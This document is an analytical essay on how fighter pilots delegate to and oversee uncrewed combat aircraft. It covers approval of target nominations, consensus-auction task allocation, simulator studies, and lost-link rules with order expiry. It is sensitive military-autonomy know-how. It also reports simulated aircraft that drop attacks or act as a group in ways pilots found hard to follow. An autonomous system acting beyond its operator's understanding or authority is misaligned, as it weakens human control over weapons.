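Critics argue that someone who approves a machine's nominations every few seconds exercises little judgement. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) collects the main objections to military decision-support software, namely that it may strengthen people's tendency to defer to machines and to act when they should wait, lead to more harm to civilians, and weaken human control over weapons.

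Wood and colleagues themselves argue that criticisms of one kind of system don't always apply to another. Software that sifts phone calls and social media for suspects raises different problems from software that classifies aircraft. A CCA over open sea may have only a few contacts to sort, and their speed, height and radio signals reveal a lot about what they are. A pilot may be able to decide sensibly about a fast contact in a few seconds, especially if it has just fired a missile. A few seconds is much less likely to be enough near a busy air route.

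A high approval rate doesn't show whether a pilot is checking the nominations either. Suppose the software nominates 100 targets and gets five wrong. A pilot who checks perfectly would approve 95, and one who never checks would approve all 100. Those rates are close, so the useful measurement is how many of the five wrong nominations the pilot rejects. Dudek's experiment measured something close to this, but for the effects of an attack rather than the identity of the target.

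Designers can make a quick approval better informed by letting the pilot start assessing the target earlier. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, argue that software should do more for pilots than give them finished recommendations. A CCA could report a contact's speed, height and probable identity as soon as it detects it, and update the pilot as the evidence improves. When the nomination arrives a minute later, the pilot is already familiar with the contact and spends the 7.5 seconds checking whether anything has changed. However, this takes more of the pilot's attention beforehand, and the link has to keep working for the whole minute.

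Evidence that doesn't depend on the CCA's own identification would also help the pilot, such as a list of scheduled airline flights or a track from the F-22's radar. If the slow contact matches a scheduled flight, the pilot has a reason to refuse even if the CCA's software has misidentified it.

### The comparison with a human wingman

Defenders of delegation can answer that flight leads don't approve every shot by a human wingman either. Leads agree on a plan and targeting rules with their wingmen before the flight and expect them to follow both. Penney, a former F-16 pilot, describes how a flight lead busy with one engagement may "clear off" a wingman to deal with a new threat alone. In doing so, the lead consents to what the wingman does within the briefed plan, the rules of engagement and the mission's aims.

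The wingman comparison supports approving a class of target in advance. It doesn't show that approving four nominations in 30 seconds is meaningful, because a lead who clears off a wingman doesn't check the individual shots. Anyone who defends CCAs with this comparison therefore accepts that the software may choose individual targets, which leaves open whether it is reliable enough to do so.

According to Penney, flight leads often give new wingmen specific instructions because the wingmen can't yet judge the battle well, and leave more decisions to them as trust grows. The Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit has a similar plan for CCAs. Cantwell reports that its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, said the unit treats mission autonomy like a student pilot, who masters holding position and avoiding traffic before complex tactics. The unit also wants the software to explain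 what it did and why in "pilot language" after each flight.

But a software update can make a pilot's experience with a CCA out of date, because the new version may make mistakes that the old one didn't, even if it is better on average.

A human wingman can also recognise that a situation doesn't fit the briefing. Penney describes wingmen who answer "unable", explain why, or suggest a different plan. A CCA can reject an order that breaks one of its programmed limits, but it may fail to recognise a situation its designers never considered. Penney warns that a CCA may most need detailed instructions in confusing situations, when the pilot is too busy to give them.

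CCAs' mistakes may also be more closely linked than human wingmen's. Suppose each of four wingmen has a 1% chance of mistaking a particular airliner for a fighter, independently of the others. The chance that all four do so is one in a hundred million. Real wingmen share a briefing and a radar picture, so their mistakes aren't fully independent, but each still thinks separately. If four CCAs have the same individual error rate but run the same software on similar sensor data, the chance that all four make the mistake could be close to 1%. Agreement among four CCAs about a target is therefore much weaker confirmation than agreement among four people.

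The Air Force could give a CCA stricter targeting rules than it gives a human wingman. A human wingman who holds fire when in doubt may die, and no commander would lightly ask for that. A CCA has nobody aboard, so a commander can order it to hold fire when in doubt and risk losing the aircraft, as long as no crewed aircraft depends on its protection.

A wingman who fires outside the rules can be investigated and punished, but if a CCA does so, investigators have to work out whether the fault lies with the pilot who set the rules, the planners, or the engineers. Having a named pilot approve the class of target helps settle this only if that pilot could have known how the software would interpret that class.

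### What "pilot-defined parameters" leaves to the pilot

General White's phrase "within pilot-defined parameters" could mean that the pilot picks a target and limits how the uncrewed aircraft attacks it, as in the July missile shot, or that the pilot approves a whole class of targets.

Breaking Defense's July 2026 article *The autonomous CCA wingmen of 2030 may look nothing like today’s assumptions* doesn't settle which reading is right. It reports that Pentagon guidance requires a human pilot to authorise an attack. It also describes this as a move from a human "in the loop" to one "on the loop", and compares it with the Patriot air-defence system, which can act with little human input because incoming missiles leave so little time. But those are different arrangements, because a CCA that has to wait for authorisation still has a human in the loop. The article calls it an open question whether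 one pilot can meaningfully supervise several CCAs under fire.

It also matters who defines the parameters. Suppose an order to attack a class of target needs an area, a time limit, a type of target, a maximum number of shots and a list of exceptions. At two seconds per setting, a pilot would need 40 seconds to set up four CCAs separately, but has only 30 in the busy minute. Planners would therefore have to prepare most of the settings before take-off. Dudek's system let pilots add standing rules, which apply from one order to the next and can express rules of engagement. This saves time in the air, but a pilot who accepts a planner's settings unchanged has defined very little.

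The pilot can still exercise real control over what the CCA attacks by choosing its settings. A CCA can measure a contact's position and speed fairly directly, but it may misjudge whether the contact is hostile. If the pilot allows attacks only on contacts flying faster than 400 metres a second, that rules out airliners, even with a strong tailwind, without the software having to recognise them. The limit would also prevent attacks on an enemy fighter flying at 300 metres a second, and it wouldn't protect a friendly jet flying faster than 400, so the pilot would need other limits too.

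In the busy minute, a single order to all four CCAs may be more useful to the pilot than four separate approvals. "Hold fire" takes a second or two to give, needs no images, and fits in one short message. It can protect the airliner even if the pilot hasn't worked out which contact it is. But it stops the CCAs from attacking the fighter, and it only works if the message reaches all four in time.

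## How do the uncrewed aircraft divide a task among themselves?

Either software aboard the lead aircraft assigns the jobs, or the CCAs divide them up by exchanging messages. Both methods can work well over good links, but when messages are lost, two aircraft may do the same job while another job goes undone. In one simulator experiment, pilots found aircraft that chose their own roles very helpful. Their main criticism was that they couldn't give a specific job to an individual aircraft when a mission went wrong.

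### What the order leaves open

The pilot's order in the imagined patrol doesn't specify which CCA searches which part of the area. An even split of the 60-by-40-kilometre area would give each of the three CCAs a strip of 800 square kilometres, but a CCA that is low on fuel or already at the far end should perhaps get a different share.

It also doesn't determine which CCA should use its radar. When a contact approaches, one CCA's radar may be enough, and the other two can stay hidden and use its track. If all three turn on their radars, they all give away their positions.

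One CCA may have to act as a relay between the others and the F-22, which limits where it can fly and how much it can search. If the enemy shoots one down, the remaining two have to search 1,200 square kilometres each, 50% more than before. One of them may also have to take over as the relay or the radar aircraft.

### A planner aboard the lead or a direct negotiation

A planner agent is software, usually aboard the lead aircraft, that splits a team task and assigns the parts. It collects data on each CCA's position, fuel, sensors and weapons, works out a plan and sends out vehicle tasks. Alternatively, the pilot's order goes to the whole group, and the software aboard the CCAs negotiates directly which aircraft does each part. *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) associates a central planner with control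 and transparency, and a team of cooperating agents with flexibility.

| | Planner aboard the lead | Direct negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Links needed | Both ways between the lead and every CCA | Both ways among the CCAs; the lead only has to deliver the order |
| What the messages carry | Each CCA's condition to the lead, vehicle tasks back | Short bids or claims |
| Information behind the plan | The lead's copy, as old as the last report | Each CCA's own current data |
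| If the lead's link fails | CCAs keep their last tasks | CCAs can divide the work again |
| If the CCAs split into groups | Any group out of the lead's reach keeps its last tasks | Each group divides the whole task as if it were alone |
| What the pilot can see | The whole plan | Only what the CCAs report |

Jamming affects the two methods differently because the CCAs are often closer to one another than to the pilot. In the earlier example, a jammer 200 kilometres from a CCA needed 25 times the power of an F-22 that was 40 kilometres away. Two CCAs searching neighbouring strips might be only 20 kilometres apart, and to drown out the signal between them, the same jammer needs

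(200 ÷ 20)² = 100

times their transmitting power. If all the aircraft have similar radios, a jammer that silences the planner may therefore leave the negotiation working.

The planner may also be working from old information. If a CCA's last report is 30 seconds old, the aircraft may be 7.5 kilometres from the position used in the plan. A CCA that rates its own suitability for a job can use its exact current position and fuel level. But to negotiate, every CCA has to transmit, often several times, and each transmission helps an enemy find it.

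Aircraft can avoid most of this traffic if each one computes the full plan itself. With the same information and software, they all reach the same plan, and each carries out its own part without sending a bid. But an aircraft with old information may compute a different plan without detecting the difference. The aircraft still need occasional updates on one another's position and condition, so this method works better during short breaks in communication than long ones.

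### An auction without an auctioneer

The best-known method of direct negotiation comes from Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. Their consensus-based auction algorithm needs no auctioneer, because every aircraft keeps its own table of the highest bid it knows of for each task. In its simplest form, each aircraft takes one task:

1. **Score.** Each aircraft works out how well it could do each task.
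2. **Bid.** It claims the task on which it scores highest, leaving out any for which it knows of a better bid.
3. **Share.** It sends its table to the aircraft it can reach, and they pass on what they learn.
4. **Yield.** If another aircraft has a higher bid for the same task, it gives the task up.
5. **Repeat.** Aircraft without a task bid again, until nothing changes.

Suppose the patrol area has three parts, and CCAs A, B and C have to search one each. Every part is worth ten points, minus one for each half-minute an aircraft needs to get there. (Real software would also have to consider fuel, sensors and the risk of detection.)

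| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| B's score | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| C's score | 5 | 4 | 4 |

All three aircraft first bid for task 1. After they share their bids, B and C drop out because A's bid of 9 is the highest. B then bids 7 for task 2. C scores 4 on both remaining tasks, so it may bid for task 2 first, lose to B and end up with task 3. The total score is 9 + 7 + 4 = 20, the highest total among the six possible ways to give each aircraft one task.

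If C loses contact with the other two before the auction, A and B still take tasks 1 and 2, but C knows of no other bids and takes task 1, its own best. A second search of the same area adds nothing, and no aircraft searches the third area, so the total falls to 9 + 7 = 16. *Greedy Decentralized Auction-based Task Allocation for Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) gives a similar example, in which two agents that can't communicate choose the same task and each expects the whole reward for it.

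If C can still hear the others but not transmit, it learns of their bids, yields tasks 1 and 2, and takes task 3. The total is 20 again, although A and B don't know that anyone is searching the third part. If C can transmit but not hear, it stays on task 1 and the total is 16. A CCA under emission control could therefore take part by listening, as long as it gives way to every bid it hears, even when its own score is higher. Otherwise, two aircraft would do the same task.

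Losing contact briefly also does less harm. When C's link comes back, C receives A's bid, drops task 1 and takes task 3. By then it may have flown in the wrong direction for a minute, covering about 15 kilometres.

The bids take up little of the datalink's capacity. If each entry in the table (the task, the bid and the bidder) takes 30 bits, three entries take 90, and even the most loosely packed Link 16 time slot carries 210. As with the pilot's orders, the messages are short because they leave out the evidence, so B learns that A rates itself at 9 but can't check whether that is right.

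### What the auction guarantees

Choi and colleagues proved that the aircraft will settle on a division in which no two have the same task. This holds if messages can get from every aircraft to every other, directly or through relays. The number of rounds is at most the number of tasks or aircraft, whichever is smaller, multiplied by the number of hops between the two aircraft that are furthest apart in the network. In the example, that is

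3 × 1 = 3 rounds

if all three are in direct contact, and six if A and C can reach each other only through B. If each aircraft can transmit once every three seconds, six rounds take 18 seconds, and a jet flies 4.5 kilometres in that time. That is fast enough for dividing a search but slow for reacting to a missile.

The aircraft need to agree only on the bids. A and B can have different position estimates for the same contact and still avoid taking the same task. But if their data differ, some scores may be wrong, and the agreed division may then be a poor one.

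If the scores are right, the auction's total score is at least half of the best possible. The auction gives the same result as repeatedly taking the highest score in the table and crossing out that aircraft and that task. Each choice can rule out at most two assignments in the best plan, one for the same aircraft and one for the same task. Neither can be worth more than the choice, because each choice is the highest score remaining. The best plan's total is therefore at most twice the auction's.

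The auction can fall well short of the best plan because it always assigns the highest-scoring match first, even when a lower-scoring one would lead to a better total. Suppose A scores 10 and 9 on two tasks, and B scores 9 and 1. A takes the first task and B is left with the second, for a total of 11. If they swapped tasks, the total would be 18. A planner aboard the lead could compare both assignments and choose the better one if its information was current.

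Choi and colleagues also described a version in which each aircraft bids for a list of tasks. This version guarantees at least half the best total only if a task never becomes more valuable to an aircraft because of the others already on its list. That condition is reasonable for searching separate areas, since time spent on one leaves less for the next, but less so for tasks that are only useful together, such as finding a target and then following it.

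Relaying is even harder to auction because its score depends on what the other aircraft do, which the simple auction can't represent. A relay is useless by itself but may be essential once another CCA takes a distant search area. Designers could assign the relay job first and auction the rest, or offer "distant search plus relay" as one job for a pair. Either way, a person or another program has to recognise beforehand which jobs belong together.

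Losing an aircraft also disrupts the division of tasks. If the enemy shoots down A after it has won task 1, its bid of 9 stays in the other aircraft's tables. B and C leave task 1 to A until their software decides that A is gone and deletes the bid. If the software waits 60 seconds, nobody searches that area for at least a minute, but a wait of only five seconds could make it replace a CCA that is merely silent, so that two aircraft do the same job.

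### Tests with lost messages

The simple auction works in rounds, but messages on a real link arrive at different times and sometimes in the wrong order. Later versions timestamp each entry so that older information doesn't overwrite newer information. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) extends one of these versions to handle more of the problems of running it in real time.

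Some auction designs cope better than others when messages are lost altogether. Otte and colleagues compared six auctions in which robots send bids to an auctioneer, an arrangement between central planning and direct negotiation. The auctioneer could be software aboard the lead. Some of the auctions sold tasks one at a time and others all at once. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) reports that, in this comparison, many of the auctions did about equally well with perfect communication but got worse in different ways as it failed, and that the best one depended on how reliable the link was. A demonstration over a good link therefore can't show which method to use when the link is unreliable.

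A larger and more recent comparison covers methods without an auctioneer. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) had four simulated robots visit ten targets on a 19-by-19 grid. They tested six methods, including the simple consensus auction and an asynchronous version in which robots bid for lists of tasks. They ran each method on 500 target layouts under 25 communication conditions. Some conditions dropped messages at random, some in bursts, and some depending on distance. The random and burst conditions dropped up to 70% of messages.

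Neither auction performed best. Across the impaired conditions, a genetic algorithm gave the lowest average distance of the six methods for the robot with the longest route, at 24.49 steps. This algorithm combines and alters complete team plans and keeps the best. A method in which every robot calculates the whole division for itself and sends no bids was close behind at 24.78 steps, and it sent the fewest messages for the distance travelled. The total distance travelled by all four robots was lowest when each robot predicted what its teammates would do and then exchanged claims with them to correct mistakes.

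In a separate test, the robots stood still and had to agree on how to divide all ten targets before setting off. Lott and Honary counted an agreement as stable only if every target appeared exactly once and the division stayed the same for more than ten rounds. As communication got worse, the asynchronous auction and the genetic algorithm no longer reliably produced stable agreements. The prediction method and the method without bids produced them in every condition.

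The method without bids succeeded when all the robots started with the same correct information and the targets never moved. The robots had nothing to tell each other, so lost messages could do no harm. CCAs in combat would soon have different information, which makes this success less impressive. The prediction method's result is more encouraging because its robots did have to exchange messages.

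With perfect communication, the median computing time for agreeing on ten targets ranged from 5 milliseconds to 1.3 seconds on a laptop. A CCA that can transmit only once every three seconds would spend more time waiting for its turn than computing.

The simulation was easier than combat in other ways. Messages arrived in about 0.04 seconds, nobody shot at the robots, and their collision warnings always got through. Each robot also kept a target on its list until it had visited the target or heard that a teammate had, so lost messages caused duplicate visits, but the robots eventually visited every target.

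If two CCAs lose contact and both search the same area, they only waste fuel, but duplicating an attack is more dangerous. If both keep the same target on their lists, the second may fire at something the first has already destroyed, or at a rescue aircraft that has arrived since. Designers may therefore want an isolated CCA to continue searching but to give up any attack it can't confirm is still assigned to it.

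Random losses are also easier to overcome than long outages. If half of all messages disappear at random and an aircraft sends its bid three times, the chance that all three are lost is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

If the link drops out for 20 seconds and the aircraft can transmit every three seconds, six or seven attempts in a row will fail. Lott and Honary's auctions sent only the entries in the bid table that had changed, which saves capacity. On a poor link, the software should also resend the full table now and then, or one lost message may leave an aircraft with an old bid for a long time.

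### Pilots whose aircraft settled their own roles

In *Kooperative Führung mehrerer unbemannter Luftfahrzeuge aus einem einsitzigen Kampfflugzeug*, a doctoral thesis at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, Gangl (2015) tested how pilots cope with uncrewed aircraft that divide the work among themselves. Six German Air Force pilots, all also qualified to operate drones, each flew five missions in a single-seat fighter simulator with three uncrewed combat aircraft.

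The pilot had to bomb a ground target behind enemy air defences. To start the mission, the pilot told the three uncrewed aircraft the objective and what the crewed fighter would do. The uncrewed aircraft then decided among themselves which would attack each missile site, photograph the target, mark it with a laser for the pilot's bomb and photograph the damage. The pilot could follow their plan on a map and a timeline but couldn't give orders to an individual aircraft. Gangl, Lettl and Schulte (2013), in *Single-Seat Cockpit-Based Management of Multiple UCAVs Using On-Board Cognitive Agents for Coordination*, had also proposed that the aircraft explain themselves to the pilot, and in some of the missions the aircraft did so with spoken reports.

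The pilots completed 26 of the 30 missions, and the enemy shot down no aircraft. Except in cases of technical failure, the uncrewed aircraft attacked every missile site known beforehand. The pilots did not feel overloaded. Some got bored on long stretches and started playing with the new controls.

All four failures happened because software crashed for the aircraft that was supposed to mark the target. Gangl treats these crashes as technical faults in the simulation rather than flaws in the concept. But from the pilot's point of view, the team had lost an aircraft, no other aircraft marked the target, and the pilot could not order one to do it. A real CCA can also crash, get jammed or be shot down, so the missions were an unplanned test of whether the remaining aircraft would cover for a lost one.

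The pilots still generally rated the uncrewed aircraft as very helpful. Before the experiment, they had disagreed widely about whether leading such aircraft from a fighter was a good idea, and afterwards their opinions were clearly more favourable. Their main complaint was that leading the aircraft only as a team was too rigid. When a mission got stuck or did not develop as they wanted, they usually wanted to give a specific job to a specific aircraft. They also preferred to see each aircraft's activities listed separately.

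The uncrewed aircraft also changed the plan in response to the pilot's movements. When an unexpected missile site appeared, the pilot usually turned away at once. The software on the uncrewed aircraft then detected no further danger to the fighter, so they left too. They attacked only 28% of these sites. Leaving the others alone may have been the right decision, but the pilot had made it indirectly, by turning away.

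Gangl's evidence that pilots lost awareness is weaker. He paused the simulation and asked pilots where things were and what was happening. The median score was 68% with all the displays and spoken reports, and 57% without the timeline and other timing information, a difference that could be due to chance. He didn't compare these scores with scores from missions in which pilots assigned the roles themselves, so they don't measure how much awareness pilots lost by leaving this to the aircraft. Each display setup was also used in a different mission, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the displays from the effect of the mission.

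The missing timing information had a clearer effect on how well the pilots kept up with their team. With full information, they were usually within about 12 seconds of the ideal position in the plan. Without the timing information, they were off by an average of 135 seconds, in which a jet flying at 250 metres a second covers almost 34 kilometres. The pilots no longer knew when the uncrewed aircraft would finish clearing the way, although those aircraft were still in contact with one another. A pilot could therefore fall out of step with a CCA team that divides its work perfectly if the link is too poor to report the result.

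As a trap, one mission had the aircraft find a military ambulance where the pilot expected a weapons transporter. All six pilots noticed and called off the attack, but they took 32 seconds on average, compared with 8 seconds for the correct targets, even though the ambulance had prominent red crosses and they had only one target to check. The 7.5 seconds per decision in the earlier example of a busy minute would have been much too short.

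Earlier experiments by Meitinger and Schulte in Munich gave the software even more initiative. One pilot flew with four uncrewed aircraft that acted as teammates, pursuing the mission's objective without waiting for the pilot to assign tasks. According to Heilemann and colleagues, the group developed complex behaviour that the pilot could find hard to understand. Each aircraft followed its own rules, but no rule specified how the group would behave as the aircraft reacted to one another.

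Heilemann and colleagues conclude that designs in which aircraft negotiate how to divide a team task, including Gangl's, reduced pilots' awareness and control and made pilots complacent. This is harsher than Gangl's own results, which support the loss of control and show some boredom but don't establish a large loss of awareness. The assessment is also not independent, because Schulte worked on all of these experiments and on the planner agent that Heilemann and colleagues propose instead. In Heilemann and colleagues' own tests, pilots gave orders to a whole team faster and with less room for error, but sometimes still needed to direct a single aircraft.

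### What the pilot can fix beforehand

A pilot can rule out particular assignments and leave the rest to the CCAs. Suppose A carries the most missiles, and the pilot doesn't want to risk it on task 1. A then bids 6 for task 2, B takes task 1 with 8, and C takes task 3. The total falls from 20 to 18. Only A needs to receive the pilot's order, because B and C adapt when they receive the bids. If the order doesn't reach A, A will win task 1 as before.

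The pilot could also discourage an assignment without banning it, for example by taking two points off A's score for task 1. A then bids 7, B wins with 8, and the division is the same as with the ban. If B gets shot down, the results differ. With the ban, C takes task 1 and A takes task 2, for a total of 11. With the deduction, A outbids C for task 1 and C takes one of the others, for a total of 13 by the original scores. The deduction leaves the team more flexible, but the ban is easier for a busy pilot to remember and predict.

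Default tasks help when an aircraft loses its link. If the plan says that C searches the third area whenever it can't receive messages from the others, the total stays at 20 when C loses contact, instead of falling to 16. Defaults work well only while the situation resembles what the planners expected, so they suit search areas and relay positions better than moving targets.

The pilot could also decide before take-off that A switches on its radar first, and B only if A leaves the group or reports a fault. This prevents all three from switching on together, but if A disappears without sending a message, the group has no radar until the waiting time is over.

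Another rule could limit how often the CCAs swap jobs. When A scores 9 on a task and B scores 8, a slight change of course can put B ahead. If they swapped each time this happened, they would waste fuel and confuse the pilot. The plan would be steadier if they swapped only for an improvement of at least, say, two points. Gangl's pilots wanted regular reports of what each aircraft was doing, and they would need fewer of them if the plan changed less often.

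Mission planners would have to set most of these rules, because a pilot in combat has no time to adjust scores. In the air, the pilot needs a quick way to override the result, such as "B, take task 1". This requires a working link to B, and B's software must tell the other aircraft that the order came from the pilot. Otherwise, A may outbid B again.

### What is public about real CCAs

The published accounts of CCA flights don't reveal how the aircraft divide their work. In the October 2026 formation flight that Shield AI described, the CCAs could have used an auction, a planner aboard one of the jets, or roles that engineers had fixed before take-off. The experiments described here show which methods are possible, but they aren't evidence of which ones the Air Force has bought.

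The Air Force's plan to use mission software from several companies could make direct negotiation harder. The common standard, as publicly described, connects mission software to flight software, but bidding would also require the companies to agree on what a score means. Suppose C runs another company's program, which rates aircraft more generously and gives C a 10 for task 1 instead of a 5. C wins task 1, B takes task 2, and A is left with task 3. By the original scores, the total is

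5 + 7 + 2 = 14,

which is less than the 16 the team achieved when C had no contact at all. The auction has worked as designed, no two aircraft have the same task, and the pilot's display would show nothing wrong. Software from different companies therefore needs testing together, with the same situations and a check on whether each program's scores match how well its aircraft then does the job.

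## What do the uncrewed aircraft do when they cannot reach the lead pilot?

In 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that CCAs would fly home by default if they lost communications, according to Breaking Defense's *CCA drones may not be tied to NGAD, need line-of-sight control* (2024). He also noted the drawback that this "takes them out of the fight". If every CCA turns back when its link fails, an enemy can remove all three from the imagined patrol, along with their six missiles, just by jamming their links.

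The rules in the production aircraft aren't public and may not be final. In October 2026, the Air Force still had to test, among other things, how the aircraft behave when communications are interrupted, according to Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*.

### From waiting to going home

A CCA can try several other responses before aborting the mission. The table starts with the one that depends most on regaining contact with the lead pilot.

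| Response | What triggers it | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regain contact | A few missed messages | Another antenna, frequency or relay, or a move towards the pilot | Moving interrupts the task, and calling reveals the CCA's position |
| Hold | The next step needs an answer from the pilot | A safe place to circle | Uses fuel and achieves little |
| Finish the current task | Contact hasn't returned, but the order is still valid | An order with clear limits | The pilot may have tried to cancel it |
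| Move to a task agreed beforehand | The current task ends, or the silence passes a set limit | A stored fallback task | The situation may have changed since planners wrote it |
| Accept another controller | The lead pilot stays silent and an authorised controller calls | A list of who may take over | Two people may end up giving orders |
| Go home | Low fuel, damage, or no valid task left | Working navigation and a safe route | The formation loses the aircraft |

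Flying a short way back can help a lot. In the earlier jamming example, with the F-22 40 kilometres behind the CCA and the jammer 200 kilometres ahead, the jammer needed 25 times the F-22's power. If the CCA flies 20 kilometres back, which takes 80 seconds, the jammer needs

(220 ÷ 20)² = 121

times the power. If a hill is blocking the signal, climbing may be enough.

Finishing the task can be easier for the pilot to predict than holding, though it may look bolder. A pilot who knows a CCA's search route can estimate where it is without hearing from it.

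Some evidence suggests that another controller could direct the CCAs. Janes reports that a single operator aboard an Australian E-7 took control of two MQ-28s for a mission against an airborne target. Taking over suddenly from a fighter pilot would be harder, as it is for a pilot who must take over from a ground centre mid-fight.

Drones in civil airspace need a fixed plan for going home. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, the FAA's guidance for American air traffic controllers, says the plan should include at least a route, altitudes, places to circle, communications procedures, and points where the flight can end if recovery is impossible. *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, a NASA paper, stresses that the aircraft must be predictable so that controllers can keep other traffic away from it. In combat, friendly forces need a CCA to be just as predictable, but an enemy who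 learns its route can wait along it.

### Telling a dropout from a long silence

Suppose the pilot's radio sends a message every three seconds, or 800 over a forty-minute patrol, and half are lost at random. If a CCA turned for home whenever it missed three in a row, it would do so about 50 times per patrol. If it waited until it had missed twenty in a row, which takes a minute, random losses alone would send it home on only about one patrol in 2,600.

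A few seconds of silence is therefore only weak evidence that something has changed, while a minute is strong evidence. In practice, messages are often lost in bursts, so the limit may need to be longer. A CCA's first response should always be easy to undo, and it should give up its task only after a long silence. A pilot who plans to stay silent can also tell the CCAs when to expect the next call, so that they start counting from then.

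A link that fails in only one direction is harder to detect. The FAA counts the loss of either direction as lost link, according to UAS Vision's *FAA Ads UAS to Lost Link Procedures*. But the aircraft may detect the failure only when commands stop arriving, not when its own reports fail to get through.

Two MQ-1 Predators, the smaller predecessor of the Reaper, crashed in 2016 after datalink problems. According to a U.S. Air Force accident report, the crew of one believed that the link had failed in both directions and that the aircraft was flying its stored emergency mission. It was in fact receiving commands again, with the throttle at idle, and it descended until it hit the ground. According to a second Air Force report, the other crew stopped receiving usable information from their aircraft, but it kept responding to their commands and never started its emergency mission. Their inputs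 sent it into a spin.

A CCA flies itself, so a forgotten throttle setting shouldn't crash it. But its pilot could make the same mistake about orders and assume that a CCA is flying home when it is still patrolling. To guard against this, every routine message could include the number of the last message received from the other side. If the pilot's messages keep arriving but stop confirming the CCA's reports, the CCA's software can tell that its reports aren't getting through.

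### How orders age

If a CCA is to carry on alone, its order should tell it when to stop by including an expiry time, a boundary and a condition for abandoning the task. The patrol order already includes a forty-minute limit and the border as a boundary. Low fuel is an obvious condition for abandoning the task. If home is 300 kilometres away, the flight back takes 20 minutes, so with a ten-minute reserve the CCA has to leave when it has 30 minutes of fuel left.

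How fast an order ages depends on how fast its subject moves. The patrol area stays put, but the fast contact doesn't. Suppose a CCA's sensor can find an object anywhere within 15 kilometres of its last reported position. If the object flies at 300 metres a second, an order to inspect it is good for

15,000 ÷ 300 = 50 seconds.

For a ship moving at 15 metres a second, the same order lasts almost 17 minutes. It can last longer if the CCA is tracking the object with its own sensors instead of relying on the old position. The expiry should be a clock time, such as 14:20, because an order that lasts "ten minutes" will run too long if a relay delivers it late.

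Short expiry times limit the harm when the pilot's attempt to cancel an order doesn't get through, but they require the pilot to transmit more often. Renewing the patrol order every two minutes would take 20 transmissions in forty minutes, which is a lot for an F-22 that is trying to stay hidden. A long expiry time for searching and a short one for riskier tasks would be a reasonable compromise.

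A CCA can only stay within a boundary if it can determine its own position. If an enemy jams satellite navigation as well as the datalink, and the CCA's position error grows by 100 metres a minute, the CCA should stay an extra 1.5 kilometres from the boundary after 15 minutes of jamming.

These limits don't capture the purpose of the order. CSIS argues that delegation should extend the commander's intent and leave CCAs free to use initiative within the limits of the mission. The patrol is meant to report what the CCAs find, but without a link nobody receives the reports. A human wingman would probably realise this and fly back into radio range. A CCA might do so only if its orders contain a rule such as "if no report gets through for two minutes, send one aircraft back".

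The US Navy is working on how to load such plans into an aircraft, and tested a system called Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning with an MQ-20 on 10 September 2026. AVweb's *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* (2026) says that people set the aircraft's role, timing, authorities and limitations in the Navy's planning software, and the new system translated these into a format the aircraft could use. Ceder (2026) reports that the team then sent the plan to the MQ-20 and watched it carry out the instructions.

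General Atomics makes a larger claim in its press release, Seapower's *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026). The company says the software received objectives, constraints and threat information, and adapted the plan in flight while working with real and simulated participants. Its earlier project description, GA-ASI (2026), also mentioned settings for rules of engagement and "AI decision thresholds", which presumably control how certain the software must be before it acts.

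The accounts don't list the limits in the September plan or mention anyone cutting the link. The test is therefore evidence that planners can put limits into a form the aircraft can use, but not that the aircraft behaves sensibly when it has only those limits to guide it.

An earlier Navy test, in December 2025, was closer to the imagined patrol. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* reports that a simulated F/A-18 ordered two uncrewed BQM-177A jets to defend patrol areas, and that the jets responded when two simulated enemies approached. The article doesn't mention a lost link either.

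### Fifteen minutes without the pilot

Suppose the F-22's last message arrives twelve minutes into the patrol. CCA A is tracking both contacts with its infrared sensor. The pilot hasn't authorised any attack in advance, so the weapons stay locked.

After 10 seconds, the CCAs have missed three messages. They should continue their tasks because the fast contact has flown only three kilometres and every order is still valid. They can try other antennas and check whether any CCA can still reach the F-22. A keeps tracking, which doesn't require it to transmit, and stores its report.

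After 2 minutes, the contact may be 36 kilometres from where the pilot last saw it. Anyone relying on that position would have to search about 4,100 square kilometres, much more than the whole patrol area, so an order to inspect the contact there has expired, but the patrol order still applies. B, which is closest to the F-22, flies back with A's report, and C takes over part of B's search. If the fast contact comes too close, A can retreat or switch on its radar, which the pilot's order allows when something approaches. But A may gain little by revealing itself while its weapons are locked.

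After 15 minutes without contact, the patrol order still has 13 minutes to run, but the pilot may have changed the plan, gone home or been shot down, so an unexpired order is a poor reason to continue. Planners could set a separate limit on how long the CCAs keep patrolling without contact. For example, after ten minutes the CCAs would move to a holding area further from the enemy, where a command aircraft could reach them more easily. By the fifteenth minute they would be there or on their way, ready to accept an authorised controller. If nobody called before they were down to 30 minutes of fuel, they would go home.

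### A stand-in for the lead

In the patrol, the CCAs can still exchange messages after losing contact with the pilot, but they need a way to coordinate. They could divide the work by auction, or one of them could run the planner. Public accounts of CCAs don't specify which aircraft would lead. The simplest rule is a list fixed before take-off, in which A leads, B takes over if A is gone, and C is next after B. The CCAs could instead pick whichever aircraft has the most fuel or the best link, but a fixed list is easier for the pilot to remember.

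The stand-in should take over coordination without gaining the pilot's authority. It could change which CCA searches each area, acts as a relay or uses its radar. It could also tighten limits, for example by ending the search early to save fuel. But it shouldn't be able to enlarge the area, extend the time, cross the border or add a type of target, so that a faulty stand-in could waste the mission but not expand it.

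If A loses contact with B and C, there may be two leaders, because A continues to act as leader while B takes charge of itself and C. Computer networks often handle this by allowing a group to make changes only if it has more than half the members. Under that rule, B and C could divide the search again, while A would keep its existing task. But if four CCAs split into two pairs, neither pair could change anything.

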